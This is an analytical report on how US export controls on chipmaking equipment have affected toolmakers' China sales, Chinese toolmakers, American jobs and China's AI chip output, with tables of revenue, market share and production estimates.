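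Lam's figures allow a more direct test. Its sales to already restricted companies fell by about $900 million between its 2023 and 2024 financial years. Tokyo Electron sells many of the same kinds of machine, but it can't have picked up the whole amount. To do so, its own sales to such companies would have had to start from about $330 million in 2023. Those sales made up 24.6% of its China revenue that year, so its total China revenue would have been only $1.3 billion, less than a quarter of what it was a year later.

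A more realistic assumption is that Tokyo Electron's China revenue grew that year by no more than two-thirds, which is how much the five companies' combined China sales grew over two years. Its sales to already restricted companies would then have risen by less than $400 million. Even if that entire increase replaced American sales, it would equal less than half of what Lam lost. The comparison is rough because the two companies' financial years differ and Lam's 2023 sales to restricted buyers were unusually high.

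There is no sign of large Japanese gains in worldwide market shares either. In deposition, the American share stayed about the same between 2019 and 2024 while Japanese companies lost about 5.5 percentage points, according to CSET. In dry etching, American companies lost 4 points, but Japanese companies also lost share. Tokyo Electron could still have gained share in China at American companies' expense while losing it elsewhere.

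Foreign suppliers may still have replaced American sales at particular fabs. Records of sales to YMTC alone, which lost its American suppliers' support in 2022, would be much better evidence than company totals.

### Stockpiling and new fabs

In a November 2024 CSIS analysis of the equipment market, Gregory Allen found that the three large American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). The same was broadly true of ASML, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, a Japanese company that makes chip-testing equipment. Because the American companies shared in this growth, it can't be explained by foreign suppliers replacing American sales.

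Allen thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation. The US government had said since 2022 that it would update its controls every year, so Chinese fabs had good reason to buy machines before they needed them. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, said Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they had already bought. A Lam executive described "inventory stocking" the following month. Allen concludes that many of the machines had probably not been installed yet.

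Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge* reports that by October 2025 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, was dismissing concerns about stockpiling. The concerns and his dismissal could both be partly right, because a fab can order a machine early and still install it once the building is ready. That kind of stockpiling mainly changes when a sale takes place. It adds to demand only if the fab buys machines or spare parts it would otherwise never have needed.

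China was certainly building fabs. The House committee says state-owned companies provided 69% of the five toolmakers' 2024 revenue from China, and that such companies' share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue more than doubled in two years. State owners can keep building when chip prices are low, which may be why Chinese orders rose while other customers cut back.

CSIS argues that the controls also led Chinese fabs to buy fewer advanced tools and more tools for older chips, while fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere bought the advanced ones instead. ASML plans in roughly this way. "It is the global demand for wafers that drives our modeling", Dassen told analysts in 2024. If this is right, some of the sales that American suppliers lost in China moved to other countries and did not go to foreign competitors.

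US trade statistics are also a poor guide to whether foreign suppliers replaced American sales, because the American companies have moved production abroad. In 2016, the three American companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all US exports of such equipment to China. By 2024, the ratio was 3.1. Someone who looked only at US exports could mistake a machine that Lam built in Malaysia and sold to China for a lost sale.

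### Sales since 2024

American toolmakers' revenue from China fell roughly 10% from 2024, to about $19 billion in their 2025 financial years. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* gives $8.53 billion for Applied Materials, $6.21 billion for Lam and $4.01 billion for KLA. The table shows China's share of each toolmaker's worldwide revenue.

| Toolmaker | Financial year 2024 | Financial year 2025 | Later forecast |
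|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | 37% | 30% | |
| Lam Research | 42% | 34% | |
| KLA | 43% | 33% | |
| Tokyo Electron | 44% | More than 40% | About 35% in the year to March 2026 |
| ASML | 36% | 29% | About 20% in 2026 |

Lam's China revenue was about $6.3 billion in 2024, according to the committee's figures, and barely changed in 2025. China's share of Lam's sales fell because the rest of its business grew. The steady revenue is surprising because about half of the 2024 total came from companies that were restricted only later, many of them in December 2024. Lam's 2025 financial year ended in June, so it included five months before those listings. Lam may also have found other customers or received licences.

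Applied Materials gives a higher estimate of the damage. Its finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that the cumulative effect of US restrictions was equivalent to about 10% of the Chinese market in its 2024 financial year and more than double that in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. These figures estimate how much of the market the rules affected, but they don't show who, if anyone, supplied those customers instead. Applied also has an interest in the answer.

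The five largest Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell for the first time in the year to March 2026, to ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion). They should have risen if Japanese companies were taking over these customers. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), which summarises reporting by Nikkei, gives the fall as both 10% and 12%. Sales by Tokyo Electron, Screen Holdings and Kokusai Electric fell by nearly 20%, while companies that mainly test, cut or grind finished wafers did better. The three whose sales fell most are the most likely to compete with American firms, and the fall came in the same period that Applied says it lost the most access.

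The committee's early figures for 2025 suggest the same thing. In the first months of the year, Tokyo Electron and ASML sold less to restricted companies than in 2024, even though the US government had just listed several more of their customers. This could have been only a delay, because a supplier may pause shipments after a large customer is listed while its lawyers work out what it can still ship.

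ASML's results fit stockpiling less well than the Japanese suppliers' results do. In October 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected China sales to "decline significantly" in 2026 from their very high level in the previous two years (Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026* (2025)). In July 2026 Dassen still expected China to provide about 20% of the year's sales (TMTPost's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右* (2026)), but ASML had meanwhile raised its forecast for total sales, so the China sales it expected, in euros, had risen. Dassen said the extra demand was mainly for logic chips to serve the Chinese market.

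ASML raised the lower end of its annual forecast again in October, bringing the range to €44–45 billion, according to Yicai's *阿斯麦：第三季度净利润49.6亿欧元* (2026). With China accounting for a fifth of that, ASML's sales there are on course to reach about €8.9 billion, only about a tenth less than in 2024, when they were about €10 billion at the committee's exchange rate. If most of the 2024 orders had been for a stockpile, sales should have fallen much further by now.

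Single quarters are unreliable for this comparison because a few dozen scanners arriving a month earlier or later can change China's share of sales a lot. China accounted for 42% of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce.

Demand for AI chips has more than made up for weaker Chinese orders. In October 2026, Tokyo Electron forecast that its operating profit would rise by 87% to ¥1.17 trillion, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). ASML (2026) plans to increase its capacity for immersion DUV machines by 30% in 2027, from about 130 in 2026. Both suggest that growth no longer depends on selling more to China each year, which strengthens CSIS's argument about demand moving elsewhere.

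### Chinese toolmakers

When American and Japanese suppliers lose sales in China at the same time, Chinese toolmakers are the obvious candidates to have gained them. In 2023 they supplied 9.6% of the equipment that customers in China bought, according to CSIS, although the research firm Bernstein put their share at 15%. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to about 35% in 2025, according to a DigiTimes estimate that Tom's Hardware cites. These are probably shares of new purchases, although the article describes them as shares of equipment in use. Fabs keep machines for many years, so the share in use is unlikely to rise ten points in one year. The estimates may also cover different kinds of equipment, so the exact increase since 2023 is uncertain, though clearly large.

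The Chinese government unofficially requires chipmakers to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers when they add capacity. YMTC's third fab in Wuhan has already passed that level. The target for older chips should rise to about 70% by 2027, according to a Newswitch report that TrendForce cites. Because of these rules, both Lam and Tokyo Electron can lose orders for tools that the US and Japanese governments allow them to sell.

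Chinese companies' progress depends heavily on the type of machine. The worldwide shares below come from CSET.

| Tool type | Chinese gain, 2019–2024 | Chinese share in 2024 | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping | 17 points | 35% | Mattson, NAURA |
| Dry etching | 9 points | 11% | NAURA, AMEC |
| Physical vapour deposition | 9 points | 10% | NAURA |
| Polishing | 8 points | About 11% in 2023 | Hwatsing |
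| Chemical vapour deposition | 6 points | 7% | Piotech, NAURA |
| Atomic layer deposition | None | Under 1% | |
| Lithography | Almost none | Very small | Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment |

The largest gain was in dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist. They were a $300 million market in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. The leading supplier, Mattson, is based in the United States but counts as Chinese because a Beijing company bought it in 2016.

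Polishing is probably the clearest case of a Chinese company replacing an American one. The Chinese share of the world market for polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it through Hwatsing, a company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University. American companies, led by Applied Materials, lost 7 percentage points of market share between 2019 and 2024. Hwatsing's customers include SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Its share rose just after the October 2022 controls and YMTC's addition to the US Entity List, which may have pushed some of these customers to change supplier. But Hwatsing had been developing its machines for years, and they may also have become good enough around that time.

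Competition among Chinese toolmakers is already cutting into their profits. AMEC's revenue rose 36.6% in 2025, to 12.4 billion yuan, but its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) fell to 39.2%. NAURA's margin also fell. Charles Shi, the Needham analyst, told Nikkei that the companies were undercutting one another for business that foreign suppliers used to have.

SiCarrier, the toolmaker owned by the Shenzhen government investor, is harder to judge because it publishes few figures. CSET's data also leave out tools a group makes only for its own use, so they could miss much of what Huawei and its partners are doing. Huawei has been sending engineers to NAURA and SiCarrier to help develop their machines, according to TrendForce. The House committee says SiCarrier raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, which would value that subsidiary at $11.2 billion,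 but the news report it cites said only that the company was seeking the money.

State support for the wider industry is better documented. The three rounds of China's national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, total about $100 billion, including $48 billion in the latest round. Not all of that money is for toolmakers, but the committee says the latest round focuses on them. NAURA alone received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the broad US controls, according to CSIS.

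Lithography remains the main exception. TrendForce reports that customers are testing an immersion machine for 28 nm chips from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that rumours of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV lithography sent shares in equipment companies down sharply in July 2026. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that Fouquet said in October that Chinese lithography companies had made little significant progress and posed no competitive threat to ASML. Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, but nobody has yet shown a Chinese immersion machine in mass production.

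### Whether the controls caused their rise

The Chinese government wanted its own chipmaking-tool companies long before the export controls, although critics often argue that the controls create these competitors to American companies. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2015, an official roadmap set a target of making half the country's tools for 90–32 nm chips at home by 2020. It also called for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

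CSIS uses this history to argue that the controls didn't start the Chinese push. In its data on eight listed Chinese toolmakers, research spending was already growing very fast before the 2022 controls and grew somewhat more slowly afterwards. If the controls had caused the boom, that growth should have sped up. One possible reason it didn't is that the companies were already spending nearly as much as they could use.

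CSET gives the controls more weight, saying they accelerated China's efforts because fabs that couldn't get foreign machines had more reason to buy Chinese ones and help improve them. That help is valuable to a new toolmaker because some faults appear only after a fab has run thousands of wafers through a machine.

The two positions are compatible, and "hastened" is a better description than "caused". In 2018 the United States briefly cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. A year later YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls, although no significant US controls applied to it yet. The campaign involved more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. Relaxing today's rules probably wouldn't persuade YMTC to trust American suppliers again.

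The controls have also slowed Chinese toolmakers by cutting off American parts and expertise, so the overall effect is hard to measure. Chinese companies have gained the most in polishing, etching and some kinds of deposition, and the least in lithography and atomic layer deposition, where many of the strictest controls apply. This could mean that the strict controls work, or just as easily that these machines are the hardest to make, which is partly why governments chose to control them.

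The House committee argues that controlling only a few tools helps Chinese toolmakers, because they can replace those tools first and learn from working with busy fabs. The committee would restrict nearly all tools at once, so that Chinese toolmakers had to replace every kind of machine while their customers were shrinking. This is plausible for lithography, where a fab without a scanner can't produce much for a toolmaker to learn from. In etching it could easily backfire, because AMEC and NAURA already make usable machines, and a ban on sales by Lam and Tokyo Electron would leave Chinese fabs with little choice but to buy from the Chinese companies.

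## What the lost sales have meant for American workers

American toolmakers probably employ fewer people than they would have without US export controls. But revenue at Applied Materials and Lam Research has grown strongly since 2024, and sales lost to foreign suppliers can explain only a small part of any job loss. The largest estimates of job losses, in the hundreds of thousands, are for a hypothetical ban on selling American chips to China, not the current rules on chipmaking tools.

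### From a barred sale to a lost job

The argument about jobs is that when a rule stops an American company from selling a machine, the company loses revenue. It would then build fewer machines, do less servicing or spend less on research, and eventually employ fewer Americans.

Export controls do not necessarily reduce American employment. A company that loses a Chinese order may sell the machine to someone else, and the threat of controls can even raise sales for a while. Lim (2025), in *The U.S.’s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm about Washington’s chip war*, reports that stockpiling initially helped the equipment makers, so the controls may have supported some American jobs before they removed any.

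Weak sales in China don't always reduce research either. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Applied's revenue from China was 2% lower than a year earlier, but its research and development spending was 22% higher (Applied Materials, 2026). The company might have spent even more if it had received more Chinese orders.

How much a lost sale affects American workers depends on where the work would have been done. Applied has opened a $500 million campus in Singapore that more than doubles its advanced cleanroom capacity there, and Lam is expanding in Malaysia. If either company loses an order for a machine it would have built in Southeast Asia, much of the lost factory work is there, although American engineers may have designed the machine. Service engineers usually work near the customer, so when American companies withdrew from YMTC's advanced lines in 2022, many of the people who lost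 that work were probably in China.

### Companies that lost Chinese customers

The best evidence on existing controls comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the New York Federal Reserve, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The economists matched the Commerce Department's lists of Chinese organisations with records of their suppliers. Their financial data cover 126 American companies with a listed customer. The economists compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, from three years before the listing to three years after it.

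Revenue at the affected companies fell by 8.6% relative to the others, and employment fell by 6.6%. Their capital spending did not fall significantly. The economists think the companies still expected good long-term opportunities and cut staff as a short-term adjustment.

The affected companies also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared further controls or illegal resale. They didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the ones they lost.

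Some of the lost sales seem to have gone to foreign rivals. Non-American companies that already supplied the listed Chinese firms saw their revenue rise, and the effect was stronger for those based in US-allied countries. This is good statistical evidence of backfill, although it covers many products besides chipmaking tools.

The study doesn't show how many Americans lost their jobs at toolmakers, because its sample covers many industries and its employee figures are company totals that don't separate American from foreign staff. The financial data end in 2022, when the broad controls on chipmaking tools had just begun. The study combined listings from more than a decade, but CSIS's *Collateral Damage* presents the findings as effects of the October 2022 controls.

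The 6.6% is also measured relative to similar companies. If an affected company expands its workforce by 2% while similar companies expand theirs by 9%, that would count as a loss of roughly 7%, even though nobody has been laid off.

### A hypothetical ban on chip sales

The largest estimates come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants the government to minimize semiconductor export controls. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what would happen if American companies lost some or all of their chip sales in China, but it does not model sales of chipmaking tools.

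ITIF estimates direct job losses by dividing the lost revenue by the industry's revenue per job. American chip companies had revenue of $318 billion in 2024 and about 345,000 direct jobs, or roughly $920,000 per job. ITIF then multiplies the direct losses by 5.7 to estimate "downstream" losses, such as jobs at the logistics companies that ship the chips and the restaurants where the engineers eat.

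| Share of China chip revenue lost | Lost revenue | Direct jobs lost | Additional downstream jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ("Entity List") | $7.7 billion | Over 8,000 | Almost 50,000 |
| 25% | $19.2 billion | About 20,000 | Over 100,000 |
| 50% | $38.4 billion | Over 40,000 | Over 200,000 |
| 100% | $76.7 billion | Over 80,000 | Almost 500,000 |

The 10% in the first row is an assumption, not an estimate of what existing controls have cost. ITIF did not measure how much the Entity List has reduced revenue.

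Several other assumptions raise the totals. The model assumes that Chinese or other foreign competitors win every lost sale and that American companies recover none of the revenue in other countries. It also assumes that jobs fall in exact proportion to revenue, because ITIF couldn't determine how employment responds. In the Federal Reserve study, employment fell only about three-quarters as much as revenue. The downstream figure also doesn't account for the chance that a restaurant worker who loses a job will soon find another.

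The 5.7 multiplier comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group with an interest in showing that the industry supports many jobs. ITIF lists no funder in its acknowledgements. An earlier ITIF estimate (2019), also a projection rather than a count of jobs lost, put 18,000 to 74,000 jobs at risk over five years from a planned expansion of controls on "emerging and foundational technologies".

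### Revenue and staff at the three American toolmakers

Applied Materials has added staff even as the controls have tightened. It had 35,700 full-time employees in October 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Applied Materials to Cut 1,400 Jobs Amid Export Curbs and China Slowdown*, and 38,900 in July 2026. These are worldwide figures, so they don't show how many of the new jobs were in the United States.

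| | Financial year 2024 | Financial year 2025 | Financial year 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials: revenue | $27.18 billion | $28.37 billion | $34.45 billion |
| Applied Materials: employees | 35,700 (October 2024) | 36,100 (July 2025) | 38,900 (July 2026) |
| Lam Research: revenue | About $15 billion | $18.44 billion | $23.23 billion |

Applied's revenue figures come from the San Francisco Chronicle (2025), Applied Materials (2025) and Kwon's *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (2026). Lam's last two revenue figures come from Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and its 2024 figure is estimated from its China revenue. Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp* lists 19,400 employees.

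In October 2025, Applied Materials announced that it would lay off about 4% of its workforce, or roughly 1,400 people. Its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US regulators, includes an email in which chief executive Gary Dickerson told staff that "automation, digitalization and geographic shifts" were changing the company's needs. He didn't mention export controls, although TelecomLead's headline connects them to the cuts.

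The timing makes a connection between the rule and the job cuts plausible. Three weeks earlier, Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2025) on the Affiliates Rule had forecast that the rule would cut revenue by $110 million that quarter and $600 million in the following financial year. Revenue for the quarter was 3% lower than a year before, and the $110 million would account for about half of that fall. But Dickerson wrote in the email that many groups had already been working on the changes, and a company expecting to lose about 2% of its revenue would not normally need to cut 4% of its staff for that reason alone.

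The $600 million also does not measure Applied's actual loss, because the government suspended the rule in November 2025. Parameter reports that the suspension temporarily lifted the block on the $110 million of shipments. Lam similarly forecast that limits on shipments could reduce its 2026 sales in China by $600 million, according to Zacks' *Will LRCX's China Revenue Drop Below 30% Hurt 2026 Growth Outlook?*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) reports that Lam's revenue from China was $2.88 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026.

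Lam's clearest job losses came earlier, when it announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 1,300 jobs, or 7% of its workforce. Chipmakers were spending less on equipment at the time, and the October 2022 controls were only a few months old. The controls may well have contributed, but the slump would probably have led to some cuts anyway.

The argument applies less clearly to KLA, whose sales in China were largely holding up in early 2025 while those of Applied and Lam were falling. David Chuang, an analyst at Isaiah Research, told Lim that Chinese fabs had no domestic alternative to KLA's measurement and inspection tools. KLA's China revenue was still about $4 billion in its 2025 financial year.

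### How many jobs a lost $1 billion could represent

Revenue per employee gives a rough idea of scale. Suppose Applied loses $1 billion of sales in China in a year:

1. Its 2025 revenue of $28.37 billion, divided by 36,100 employees, comes to about $786,000 per employee.
2. $1 billion divided by $786,000 is about 1,270 jobs.
3. ITIF's multiplier of 5.7 would add about 7,250 jobs elsewhere in the economy.

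The 1,270 figure is a guess at the high end of the range, and the 7,250 figure is even less certain. Revenue per employee is an average, but a company that sells fewer machines still needs most of its researchers, lawyers and accountants. Much of a machine's price pays for parts from other companies. Some of the 1,270 employees would be outside the United States. The company might also sell the same machines to another customer, and if the lost revenue returned the following year, it might not cut any permanent jobs.

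If employment instead falls three-quarters as much as revenue, as in the Federal Reserve study, and half of the affected employees are American, Applied would lose about 490 American jobs. The one-half share is only an illustration. The estimate leaves out American suppliers, some of which would lose orders for parts.

The choice of year also changes the estimate. Using Applied's 2026 revenue and its July 2026 headcount, the first two steps give about 1,130 jobs instead of 1,270. The figure is lower because revenue grew faster than the workforce, not because a dollar of sales became less valuable to workers.

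Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were $1.23 billion in 2024. By the same arithmetic, if American companies had won all those orders, the sales would have represented about 1,600 jobs worldwide, less than 3% of the combined workforce of Applied and Lam. This is a rough upper limit on the losses from Tokyo Electron's sales, and the true figure is likely lower because probably well under $1.23 billion of those sales replaced American ones. Other foreign suppliers could add to the losses, but foreign companies would have to have taken many times as much business for the total to approach the numbers in ITIF's table.

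### Whether the demand moves elsewhere

If chip production moves to other countries when China can't expand, American toolmakers can sell to the new fabs and may lose few jobs overall. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, made this argument in 2022. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said much the same when asked whether the 2022 controls worried him about investment in China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, he replied that if customers chose not to build there, "they'll move that investment to where they can do it".

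Both men had reason to reassure investors, but sales since then partly support what they said. Applied's quarterly revenue outside China rose by 39% between July 2025 and July 2026, from about $4.8 billion to $6.6 billion. Sales in the United States grew the most, doubling to $1.37 billion. Lam Research reported that Taiwan provided 15% of its revenue in the September 2024 quarter. By the June 2026 quarter, Taiwan's share had risen to 27%, while China's had fallen from 37% to 26%.

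This doesn't prove that Chinese orders moved. Most of the growth seems to come from AI. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) attributes Applied's record results to it. Customers in Taiwan and South Korea might have bought the same machines even if Chinese fabs had faced no restrictions. In that case, American toolmakers could have had both sets of orders, if they had the capacity to fill them.

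The Federal Reserve study suggests that companies struggle to replace lost customers, but it may understate how well toolmakers can replace lost sales. Crosignani and colleagues counted customer relationships. A toolmaker already sells to most of the world's large chipmakers, so it can replace lost sales through bigger orders from them, which would not add to that count.

Whether sales elsewhere can replace those lost in China probably also depends on the type of chip. If SMIC can't make an advanced processor, a fab in Taiwan may be able to make a similar one and will need tools to do it. Sales of tools for older chips are harder to replace, because a private company elsewhere may not want to build capacity that a state-owned Chinese one would add even when prices are low. Chuang and Moonsup Shin, a consultant at Bain & Company, told Lim that the new plants in the United States and Japan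 wouldn't make those markets grow as much as China's. Shin thought India could eventually be a replacement, but it would have to build its industry almost from scratch.

When demand for chipmaking tools moves from China to another country, it helps American workers only if the buyers there choose an American supplier. This is quite likely for etching tools, because American companies have more than half of the world market. Even then, the supplier might build the machines in Singapore or Malaysia, so its sales could recover fully without all of the American factory jobs coming back.

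### Workers at American chipmakers

Workers at American chipmakers also have a stake in these sales. A Chinese memory fab can use an etching machine from either Lam or Tokyo Electron to compete with Micron, the largest American memory maker. The House committee cites an estimate that the Chinese government gave its semiconductor industry $73 billion in direct funding between 2014 and 2021, in addition to the Big Fund's investments. A Chinese company with that kind of support can accept lower prices than an American competitor can.

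Supporters of tighter controls compare this with solar panels and electric-car batteries, industries that China came to dominate with state help (for example, Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). For chips, the danger is still mostly in the future. According to ITIF, Chinese companies had 4.5% of worldwide chip revenue in 2024, while American companies had 50.4%. Chinese companies' share is larger in older chips and is growing, so American workers who make those chips are probably the most exposed.

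Many other chip workers depend on Chinese customers. American companies supplied about half of the chips that China bought in 2024, worth $77 billion. The Chinese government can retaliate against these companies, and in May 2023 it banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure. CSIS says the ban likely contributed to a 49% fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The ban can't have been the main cause, because it came late in the year and the whole memory industry was in a slump.

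These workers' interests can therefore conflict. Selling more tools to China may protect a job at Lam while helping a Chinese company undercut Micron. Restricting the tools may protect Micron from a future competitor but could also provoke the Chinese government into buying fewer American chips.

### Looser American rules or tighter allied ones

American toolmakers complain that foreign competitors can still sell to Chinese customers that US companies can't. TrendForce reports that Gary Dickerson, the CEO of Applied Materials, made this point about his company in 2025. People who agree this is unfair draw opposite conclusions from it.

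One proposed response is for the United States to loosen its own controls. This would help toolmakers' employees most directly, because their companies could compete for the orders again. They probably wouldn't win all of them back, since Chinese chipmakers now face pressure to buy domestic equipment and some no longer trust American suppliers. Loosening the controls would also give Chinese fabs more of the machines that the controls are meant to deny them. ITIF's model leaves out any security benefit from the controls, so it can't show whether the extra jobs would outweigh any loss of security.

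The other conclusion is that allies should adopt the stricter American rules. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, said the present arrangement "puts American companies last" in *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026). Representative Josh Riley, who supports the bill, said in a statement from his office that it would protect American jobs by holding everyone to the same rules. None of these announcements includes an estimate of how many jobs the bill would save.

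Tighter allied rules wouldn't return the lost orders to American companies. If Japan barred Tokyo Electron from selling an etching machine to YMTC, Lam would still need a US licence to sell one, so YMTC would have to buy from a Chinese company or do without. ITIF's estimate of American job losses depends only on how much revenue American companies lose, so it would be the same if allied companies gained nothing. The bill could reduce American toolmakers' sales further, because it would apply tighter restrictions to all fabs run by five Chinese companies, including some that American toolmakers can still supply.

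American workers could still benefit indirectly. Tokyo Electron would earn less from customers that Lam can't serve, leaving it less money to develop machines that compete with Lam's in Taiwan or South Korea. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, expects a larger benefit, saying the bill would make chipmakers expand and hire in America and allied countries instead of China over the next ten years, according to the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner. That depends on demand moving, as Wennink and Wallace predict. If it mostly disappears or goes to Chinese toolmakers, tighter allied rules could still serve a security purpose but would do little for American toolmakers' employees.

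Crosignani and colleagues suggest limiting the damage in a different way, by increasing US demand for the products that companies can no longer sell to China. The CHIPS Act of 2022 does this by subsidising American fabs, which then need tools. The researchers warn that such investments usually take years to produce new capacity, whereas a toolmaker can lose a Chinese customer on the day a new listing takes effect.

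## What the tools have meant for the US lead in AI computing power

China makes nearly all of its own AI chips with foreign tools, but those chips have not brought it close to the United States in computing power. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The main limit on Huawei's output is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so how much a tool adds to China's computing power depends on which kind of fab receives it.

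### From a scanner to a finished AI chip

An AI chip needs at least one logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and a supply of memory. The number of finished chips depends on whichever of the two runs out first:

logic sets = exposures per month ÷ exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip

memory sets = memory wafers per month × dies per wafer × memory yield ÷ memory dies per chip

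finished chips = the smaller of the two × packaging yield

computing power = finished chips × performance per chip

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 mm², and the smaller HBM version probably has four memory stacks of eight dies each. The Ascend 950 has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and which analysts use as a unit of computing power.

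| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per hour | 275 | ASML's rating for the NXT:1980Di |
| Share of that rate achieved over a month | 60% | Assumption |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 40 | Assumption |
| Logic dies per wafer | 143 | Geometry of a 300 mm wafer |
| Logic die yield | 35% | Derived from an example by Epoch AI |
| Memory dies per wafer | 500 | Assumption |
| Memory yield | 25% | Middle of CXMT's reported 20–30% |
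| Packaging yield | 80% | Epoch AI's figure for older Ascend chips |

The logic yield is a reasoned guess. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially as its area grows. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip that yields 70%. At the same defect density, a 400 mm² die would yield about 35% and an 800 mm² die 12%. The dies in Huawei's previous chip were about 665 mm² and would yield only 18%, which is probably why Huawei switched to smaller ones.

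One immersion scanner working for a 30-day month then gives:

1. 275 exposures × 720 hours × 60% = 118,800 exposures.
2. 118,800 ÷ 40 = 2,970 wafers.
3. 2,970 × 143 × 35% = about 149,000 good dies, or 74,000 pairs.
4. 74,000 × 80% = about 59,000 finished chips, if there is memory for all of them.
5. 59,000 × half an H100 = about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

Over a year that is roughly 710,000 chips, nearly half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Besides the scanner, a fab would need etchers, deposition tools and the other tools in the production sequence. The two lithography assumptions could also be too generous. With 80 exposures per wafer and a scanner that achieves only 40% of its rated speed, the result falls to a third of that number, but a few scanners can still print a lot of AI chips.

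Memory is much more demanding. At 25% yield, a wafer gives 125 good memory dies, and each chip needs 32. Matching one scanner's logic dies would take about 19,000 memory wafers a month. According to Epoch AI, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026.

### Which step limits output

The base case assumes that Chinese fabs devote four scanners to Ascend chips and 30,000 memory wafers a month to the HBM for those chips. The table changes one or two inputs at a time, and all its figures are per month.

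| Case | Logic sets | Memory sets | Finished chips | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 297,000 | 117,000 | 94,000 | Memory |
| Twice as many scanners | 595,000 | 117,000 | 94,000 | Memory |
| Memory yield rises to 70% | 297,000 | 328,000 | 238,000 | Logic capacity |
| Memory yield 70%, half as many scanners | 149,000 | 328,000 | 119,000 | Lithography |
| Memory yield 70%, logic yield halved | 149,000 | 328,000 | 119,000 | Logic yield |

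While memory is scarce, extra scanners for making logic chips do not increase China's AI chip output. If CXMT could match SK Hynix's yield of about 70%, its memory output would rise two and a half times without any new machines, and the supply of logic chips would become the limit.

Industry evidence fits the first row. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It expected Ascend production to need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month, and SMIC to stop being the bottleneck. By the arithmetic above, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.8 million Ascend 950s a year, about three times the total number of AI chips Huawei is likely to make.

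Huawei's AI chips compete with other products for SMIC's wafers. Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for wafers and HBM, Tom's Hardware reports. Huawei's phone chips use the same family of nodes. SMIC's production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for similar nodes at Taiwan's TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore began as wafers in 2025, and a tool delivered today would add no computing power for most of a year, even if the fab installed it at once.

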